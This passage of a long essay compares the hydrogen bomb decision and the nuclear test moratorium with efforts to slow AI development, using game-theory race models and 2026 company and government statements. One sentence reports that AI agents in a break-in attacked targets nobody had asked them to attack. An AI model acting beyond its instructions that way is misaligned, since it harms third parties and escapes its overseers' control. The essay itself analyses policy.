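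This is hard to reconcile with the annex he had signed, because a better design does not make a weapon of genocide less dangerous. The government's lawyer pressed him on whether he had opposed only a crash programme. In Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer concedes that the annex "opposed the program", but insists that the opposition was not permanent and unqualified. Perhaps his moral objection had always depended partly on the bomb seeming impractical. He may also have reasoned that if the Americans could find a good design, the Soviets could too. Either way, a poll of weapons scientists in 1949 would have been a poor guide to what they wanted two years later.

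### A second laboratory

Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and he campaigned for a rival laboratory. The General Advisory Committee opposed this, partly because a new laboratory would compete with Los Alamos for scarce scientists, and the Commission was also reluctant. But Lawrence supported Teller, and the air force was ready to pay for a laboratory of its own. The Pentagon was also asking for more thermonuclear work. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, the acting defense secretary, wrote that recent developments were significant enough for the special committee to re-evaluate the whole effort.

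The Commission gave way, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952 under Herbert York, a 30-year-old physicist from Berkeley. Livermore did not speed up the first hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos tested two months later, and its own first two nuclear tests, in 1953, fell far short of their expected power. Its larger effect was on later decisions. A government with two weapons laboratories can take a project to whichever one wants it, so the scientists at either have less power to slow it down. The Commission had the formal right to refuse Teller, but that right gave it less power once the air force could set up a laboratory without it.

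### Would following the advice have prevented a race?

York later came to think that Oppenheimer's committee had been right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) considered what might have happened if Truman had taken its advice. In August 1953 the Soviets tested their first bomb that used fusion, which had a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT and did not use the Teller-Ulam principle. The United States had already tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500,000 tons in November 1952. York argued that if the Americans had waited for the Soviet test before starting work, they could still have developed a full hydrogen bomb by about November 1955, when the Soviets tested theirs, or not much later. In the meantime the United States would have had many more atomic bombs and the aircraft to deliver them.

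McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, made a different argument in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb* (1982) and later in his book *Danger and Survival*. He thought the government's mistake was never to explore an agreement with the Soviets along the lines Fermi and Rabi had suggested. In 1952, Bundy had worked for a panel under Oppenheimer that considered postponing the first American test to seek a ban on such tests. Truman's officials went ahead with the test. To make his case, Bundy only had to show that the United States had little to lose by asking Stalin, whether or not he would have agreed.

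The Soviet evidence gives little reason to think that Stalin would have held back if the United States had. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, recalled in his *Memoirs* (1990) that he joined the work in mid-1948, more than a year before Oppenheimer's committee met. He wrote that "nothing could have dissuaded" Stalin and his circle from developing the bomb, and that they would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness.

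Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and had no access to Stalin's deliberations, so his view is an informed guess. He may also have preferred to believe that his own work was unavoidable. But the Soviet programme was under way before Truman gave his order, which supports Sakharov's view. Truman's announcement could still have sped the programme up. Less than four weeks later, on 26 February 1950, the Soviet government ordered work on hydrogen bomb designs.

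Sakharov's account badly weakens the claim that American restraint would have prevented a hydrogen bomb race while Stalin was alive. It weakens York's argument much less, because York allows for the Soviets continuing anyway. If he was right about the timing, the United States could have waited a few years at modest risk. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test that Oppenheimer's panel had considered postponing, and his successors might have listened to an offer. They did agree to stop nuclear testing alongside the United States in 1958, though by then both countries had the hydrogen bomb.

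Nobody in 1949 could have known any of this, because York relied on the dates and sizes of later Soviet tests. American intelligence had also just badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. Truman's decision may therefore have been reasonable at the time, even if York's reconstruction is correct.

### Should officials be able to overrule experts?

The case for letting elected officials overrule experts is strong here, because the two sides hardly disagreed about physics. Oppenheimer's committee gave the Super a better than even chance of working, and so did Strauss. They disagreed about Stalin, world opinion and the military value of a larger bomb, subjects on which nuclear physicists are not experts. The scientific panel had admitted in 1945 that its members had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. In his *Letter to President Harry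 S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the Commission was competent to judge whether the bomb was feasible and how long it would take. He thought the Defense Department should judge its military value and the State Department should judge the effect of renouncing it.

Elected officials also answer to the people who will suffer if a decision goes wrong. Voters could remove Truman, but they had not chosen Oppenheimer's committee and could not dismiss it. Scientists with the final say would not have reliably chosen restraint either. Fermi and Oppenheimer advised using the atomic bomb in 1945, though they opposed building the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Anyone who thinks scientists should have made the 1949 decision has to explain why they shouldn't have made the one in 1945.

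The main reply is that officials are entitled to overrule experts only after hearing their views, and they often hear a filtered version. This happened in 1945. Arneson justified withholding the petition on the grounds that the scientific panel had spoken for the project's scientists, but officials had chosen its four members, and the petition's signers disagreed with the panel. The army had also made it hard for scientists to form a common view.

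Truman was much better informed in 1949. He had the advisers' report and the reasons for and against it, and Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, sat on his special committee. Some of the filtering favoured the bomb's opponents. Seaborg, the adviser who missed the October meeting, had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. In his report, Oppenheimer said only that Seaborg was in Europe. The commissioners had also told Truman that perhaps ten of the bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Two weeks later, Strauss reported that new studies put the number at many hundreds.

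The reply therefore works better for Hiroshima than for the hydrogen bomb, but the hydrogen bomb decision had a different weakness, its secrecy. If officials may overrule experts because voters can hold them to account, voters need to know what the experts said. All five commissioners told Truman that public discussion was necessary, and McMahon wanted him to explain the weapon to the United Nations. Truman announced his decision in a short statement and ordered officials to release nothing more about the bomb without his approval. The government kept the advisers' report secret until 1974, two years after Truman died.

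## Why competing organisations do not slow down alone

A main argument for overruling the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb was that the Soviet Union might build one first. AI companies and governments that say they would like to slow down often give a similar reason for carrying on. They may face a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up with a result they like less than one they could reach together. A small change in what each party stands to gain can determine whether trust is enough to solve the problem or someone has to enforce an agreement.

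### Two games

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each choose between slowing down and racing before they know what the other will do. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. If both race, each gets 2. A laboratory that slows down alone gets 0, because it loses its market and the danger remains. In the first table, a laboratory that races alone gets 5. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

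| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 4 if both slowed down. The name comes from a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does.

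In the second table, racing alone pays 3.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on what B does. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to slow down if the other does and to race if the other doesn't. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B slows down. Slowing down gives A an average payoff of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore better for A when 4p > 2 + p, which means when p is more than two-thirds.

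That is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor. If A does not know what B will do and treats both choices as equally likely, racing gives A an average payoff of 2.5 and slowing down gives it 2. Two laboratories that would both happily slow down can therefore end up racing. But a public commitment, a visible halt or something similar can be enough to stop the race if it convinces each laboratory that the other will probably slow down.

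In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better however much an organisation trusts its rival to slow down. Slowing would be better only if 4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival slows. That requires p to be more than 2, which is impossible, so someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of between 1 and 2 for racing turns the first table into an assurance game, and a penalty above 2 makes slowing better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of violators, the penalty has to be twice as large.

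Laboratories can also be deterred from racing if they expect to face each other again. Suppose each laboratory slows down until the other races, and then races in every later round. A laboratory that races first gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). It does better to hold back if, after each round, the chance of another is more than one in three. But a laboratory that expects one breakthrough to put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear later rounds. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave this as a reason why rapid progress could make cooperation between AI companies harder.

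Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, listed five things that help companies cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the tables. Trust corresponds to p. The others are a large shared gain from cooperating (the 4), a small loss from cooperating alone (the 0), a small gain from racing alone (the 5 or 3) and a large shared loss from racing together (the 2). If slowing alone were worth 1 instead of 0 in the assurance game, A would need to be only 50% confident that B would slow down too.

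They also asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't compete by skipping safety tests. The answer they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products costly for every company. Competition stops organisations from being careful alone, but they can still be careful if a rule binds all of them.

Axios called the AI companies' situation in 2026 a classic prisoner's dilemma. Some of their chief executives have said they would pause if every rival did. Those statements could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because players in both prefer slowing together to racing together. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely want a joint pause and still break it.

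### A model of a race to build AI

Laboratories can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

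A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so the higher chance of winning adds seε/μ to its expected payoff. But with n equal teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes that win less safe, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

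The table applies their formulas to teams with the highest enmity (e = 1) and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

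Knowing more about rivals is also dangerous here. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can maintain a safety level of at most its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were more careful, the second team could profitably overtake it by cutting corners. When the top two teams are level, neither takes any precautions. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

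The model leaves out a good deal. Each team chooses once, so it can't respond to what a rival does. No team can stop, and none is more careful by temperament than the others. Anthropic's founders added a competitor when they left OpenAI to start their own company, and in the model an extra competitor usually makes things worse. They would presumably reply that it matters which competitor wins.

### What later work changes

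Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They called a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives about a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and over 99% when it is 50. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Except in highly decisive races, publishing every state's capability was safer than leaving each state to know only its own, because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

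Other models allow competitors to react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3%. If that month also brings a 1% risk of a disaster that ends all profits, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 5%, the firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. So growing danger can turn something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which each firm will stop if it trusts the other to stop.

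If each firm in that model immediately sees the other stop, neither goes further than it would against a rival that stood still. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information concerns what teams know about each other's strength, so it doesn't contradict this result. Knowing that a rival has stopped is different, and it helps only a firm that can still respond. Even then, faster detection can backfire when firms trust each other only moderately, because each may wait for the other to stop first.

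*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. It compares two strategies, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable at low risk, only pacing is stable at high risk, and either can be stable in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The firms in the model care only about profit, and they would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

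These models assume that people respond sensibly to risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

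In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because a player's position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and people might behave differently if one player's risks could ruin both.

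### Going ahead without a race

A dangerous project can go ahead even when nobody is competing. Suppose ten groups could each carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding to. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that one group may go ahead with a project while others hold back, even if every group wants only what is best for everyone. Each group estimates whether the project would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too high. The most optimistic group effectively makes the decision. In the late 1970s, for instance, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the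 mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two laboratories can agree exactly about the danger and still race. The unilateralist's curse is a different problem, in which groups gain nothing by being first and differ only in their judgement. Removing rivalry would not help these groups, but agreeing to follow the majority would. Groups that can't consult each other could instead demand stronger evidence before they act. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, four groups do best if each acts only when it estimates the project's value to be above break-even by at least one standard deviation of the estimate's error.

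The 65% figure holds only if the groups decide independently. If all ten rely on the same report and always reach the same conclusion, the chance is only 10%. Following the majority can also suppress good ideas. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

The same arithmetic makes it hard for many companies to pause together. If ten companies each have a 90% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all of them do is 35%. If they are also competing, the first to break the pause gives the others a reason to follow.

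### Racing against a rival that had dropped out

Organisations respond to what they believe about a rival, and those beliefs can be wrong. The Allies built the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. Yet by the end of 1942, the Germans had concluded that trying to build one would probably fail, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never organised it on an industrial scale.

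The Allies had only fragments of intelligence about Germany's bomb programme, and they knew that the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was working for Germany. General Groves sent the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out more. According to the Nuclear Museum, two physicists in Italy told the mission's officers that a German bomb would probably take at least a decade, but they had not worked on one and could offer no proof. The mission found proof in documents in Strasbourg in November 1944. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, as calling them "irrefutable".

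The Allies had therefore spent nearly two years racing against a programme that was no longer trying to build a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt in 1939 to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time, because a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a large effort. But that fear can't explain why work continued for the eight months between the Strasbourg discovery and the first test. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan.

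Something similar happened with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. President Eisenhower doubted that they were so far ahead, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he could not publish them. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the following years.

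In both cases, better information corrected the belief, but the programme continued. When a government starts a race because of what it believes about a rival, correcting that belief may not be enough to end the race.

### Would China carry on?

Feared rivals are sometimes real, and intelligence agencies can also underestimate them. American analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949. The Soviets had also started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman ordered an American one.

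The case that Chinese developers would continue if American companies stopped rests on the Chinese developers' ambitions and ability. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited this announcement when it argued that a moratorium on one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the argument to dispute it.

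Chinese developers also seem to be catching up. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap with the best American models. But comparing released models can understate the American lead, because companies sometimes hold back their best ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026.

A short lead doesn't allow much of a slowdown. If American companies were three months ahead and worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the lead would last six months. A seven-month lead would last 14 months. This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers are close partly because they learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow the Chinese developers too.

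This evidence shows that China could carry on and that it is racing while the United States races, but not what it would do if the United States slowed down. In both tables above, a laboratory that expects its rival to race does best to race too, so a race already under way doesn't show which table applies.

Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe only moderately costly, both race. If they consider it costly enough, both pause without needing assurance that the other will. In between, they may be in an assurance game, where each will pause only if it expects the other to, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake it. That last possibility should worry American officials most, because a rival would use an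 American pause to get ahead. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited but are improving as governments and the public take the danger more seriously. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a moratorium.

### Disagreement inside a company

All these models treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that treating companies as if they cared only about profit was an abstraction, which they used to study a kind of worst case. They warned that the assumption could also be self-fulfilling, because people who expect a company to behave selfishly may help make it do so.

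Competition can't explain why people in the same company disagree, because they all face the same rivals. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, held similar views of the danger, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Competition also doesn't explain why most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not want slower progress, because they were asked to assume that every project would slow down together.

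Competing organisations may fail to slow down partly because the people inside them have different payoffs. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity leads a team to take more precautions. A researcher who would be nearly as happy for a rival to build safe AI as for their own company to do so has much lower enmity than an executive whose fortune and reputation depend on winning. The researcher would therefore want more precautions, even if the two agreed about every risk. The company's choice would depend on which of them had the authority to decide.

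Colleagues can also face a dilemma among themselves, which even an agreement with every rival organisation would not prevent. The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested that a person torn between health and taste might behave like two players who each choose whether to insist or compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this model may suit corporations and governments, whose internal fights are often public. Suppose a company's safety team wants to delay a new model by six months and its product team wants no delay. Both would accept two months. If each insists on its own plan, hoping the other will give way, they may spend those two months arguing and then release the model with the tests unfinished.

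## Promises to slow down if rivals do the same

A company or government that fears slowing down alone can make a conditional commitment, a promise to act if a stated condition holds. An AI company might promise to halt its largest training runs for as long as its rivals halt theirs. The promise needs a clear trigger so that everyone can tell when the condition holds, and the parties need a way to verify that the others are keeping their word. Each party must also stand to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise, or someone will eventually break it.

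### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing unless other countries carried on. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, plus some ships, could detect most explosions above about five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October, as long as the Soviets also stopped testing. Britain made a similar offer.

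The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed no agreement. Both sides hurried to test before the talks began, and the Soviets set off two more bombs in the first days of November, after the Americans had stopped. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but that it would still refrain from testing. None of the three countries then carried out a full nuclear test for nearly three years.

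Edward Teller, who became director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1958, was a leading opponent of a halt to testing. In 1957, he and Ernest Lawrence had told Eisenhower that several more years of testing could produce "clean" bombs with little radioactive fallout. Once the moratorium began, its opponents had a better argument, that the Soviets could cheat. New American data showed that underground explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity might produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, a veteran of Los Alamos who wanted a test ban, accepted the calculation and had the awkward job of explaining it to the Soviets in Geneva.

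Weapons work continued in the meantime. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, to check that its bombs would not go off by accident. Eisenhower had approved them in secret, on the grounds that they were not weapons tests.

By the end of 1959 the talks had produced no treaty. Eisenhower let the formal suspension lapse, saying that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. By early November it had set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever exploded.

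Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he had passed Khrushchev a note that July, arguing that new tests would damage the talks. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues for meddling in politics, and Sakharov then helped design the largest bomb.

The trigger had been clear, and large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect. But the Americans could not see the Soviets preparing to test, and the only penalty for resuming was that the other side would resume too. The United States carried out an underground test within about two weeks but needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests, so the Soviets gained a head start by resuming first.

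The talks led to a treaty that covered only what each side could check from a distance. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left them free to test underground. The weapons laboratories were divided. Teller testified against the treaty, while Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

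### Pause promises in company policies

Training an AI model is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one because it is hard to detect. It happens inside a data centre, and outsiders may not learn of it until the company releases the model. The first promises AI companies made to pause relied mostly on the companies to check their own compliance.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by level of danger and set safety standards for each level. The company promised to pause training more capable models if it could not meet the standards those models required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similarliable policies. DeepMind's 2024 policy allowed for pausing development if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready.

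Anthropic's original promise to pause depended on danger, whatever its rivals did. Over the next few years the companies added conditions about rivals. A 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework contained a similar exception. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Its new policy separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and kept only a weaker commitment to consider delaying development if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

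Kaplan's reasoning makes sense if a pause by one company only changes who builds the dangerous model. But the earlier policy could also have pressured other companies, because regulators and journalists would have found it hard to ignore a company that had actually stopped. The exceptions for rivals are easy to abuse, since a company can usually find a competitor with weaker safeguards.

Amodei made an even looser promise in November 2026. He wrote in his second essay that he and his colleagues would stop if they ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The trigger for this promise is a change of mind by the people who would have to stop.

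### Offers and a halt, January to August 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He said he thought he would. Amodei, who shared a stage with him that week, said he too would prefer more time, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would become a matter for him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

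Both offers depended on other people's behaviour, and neither man proposed a date, a list of work to stop or a way to check compliance. Hassabis's condition was so broad that a single country could prevent it from being met. Amodei's was narrower because it relied on a trade restriction that the United States could impose alone, rather than on an agreement with China.

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow down. That month Amodei also published an essay on AI policy and announced alongside it a legislative proposal for testing frontier models. Anthropic intended to back the proposal with substantial funds. A testing law would be far easier to enforce than a pause because it applies to finished models, which regulators can examine.

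OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on what its rivals did. In August the company announced that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). By 28 August it was training a new model, and it released Astra soon afterwards.

The halt therefore lasted less than two months. It shows that a leading company can stop training without an agreement when it has a pressing reason of its own, but not that one would stop for a year, by which time its competitors might have overtaken it.

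### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons why he no longer thought investing in safety was enough. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

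His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
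3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to accepting the embedded evaluators, and it called on governments to make other companies do the same. The evaluators provide the verification that any later agreement would need, much as the monitoring posts discussed at Geneva would have done for a test ban, but they do not slow anything down by themselves. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Someone inside a company could notice a secret training run that no outsider would see, if the company could not dismiss or mislead them.

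The steps that would slow development depended on others. In September, Amodei also did not specify how much slower he wanted AI to advance, but he said he hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability.

Altman and Musk were among those who endorsed the essay that day. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI, matching the one step Amodei had taken alone. Berkowitz pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

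### The administration's reply

The plan needed the government's help, but President Donald Trump quickly refused it. Speaking in Ireland the next day, he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wanted to preserve the American lead because "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

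Other officials, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, gave China as the reason. House speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, and that he would rather the companies took the lead on safety. Garekar judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

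These replies address the idea of the United States stopping alone more directly than they address Amodei's proposal. In his third step, American officials would ask China whether it would slow down too, and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime. Bessent may have been right that China would refuse, but the way to find out was to offer a deal that let American inspectors check China's compliance.

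David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected that they wanted to avoid the enormous lawsuits a company could face if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks told Bloomberg that making products safe was a basic duty, and that companies should not offer to do it in exchange for immunity from antitrust or liability law, which felt to him like bargaining (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). He opposed an industry-wide slowdown but supported transparency and auditing standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent. He also preferred product liability to a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI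 to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), which noted that strict European liability rules were due to start on 9 December.

Liability is a serious alternative to a pause agreement because it binds every competitor without negotiation, as it does drug companies. It works poorly for the largest disasters, though. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Companies that expect a catastrophe to bankrupt them also have no financial reason to care whether it is large or very large.

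### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Sacks was right that any company could slow down by itself, but slowing down together is legally risky in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to deny them better products.

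Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a private group could not decide otherwise. Customers who win such a case can also collect three times their losses.

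Nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Similar public statements are not an agreement, and companies may lawfully make the same choice independently. But the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to stop executives from discussing with one another the details an agreement would need.

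Amodei had asked for government support because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed ways to structure safety talks until Washington showed more leadership.

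A broad antitrust exemption is risky because companies that may meet to decide how fast to improve their products could also use the meetings to keep prices up or smaller rivals out. A narrow exemption might cover only named safety measures, require a government official at the meetings, and expire on a fixed date.

The companies would also not need an exemption if Congress set the limit itself. They may lawfully lobby together for a law, and they could obey it without any agreement among themselves. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle only to a voluntary slowdown. In the autumn of 2026, the obstacle to a compulsory one was that the president and the speaker of the House did not want it.

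### The White House accord

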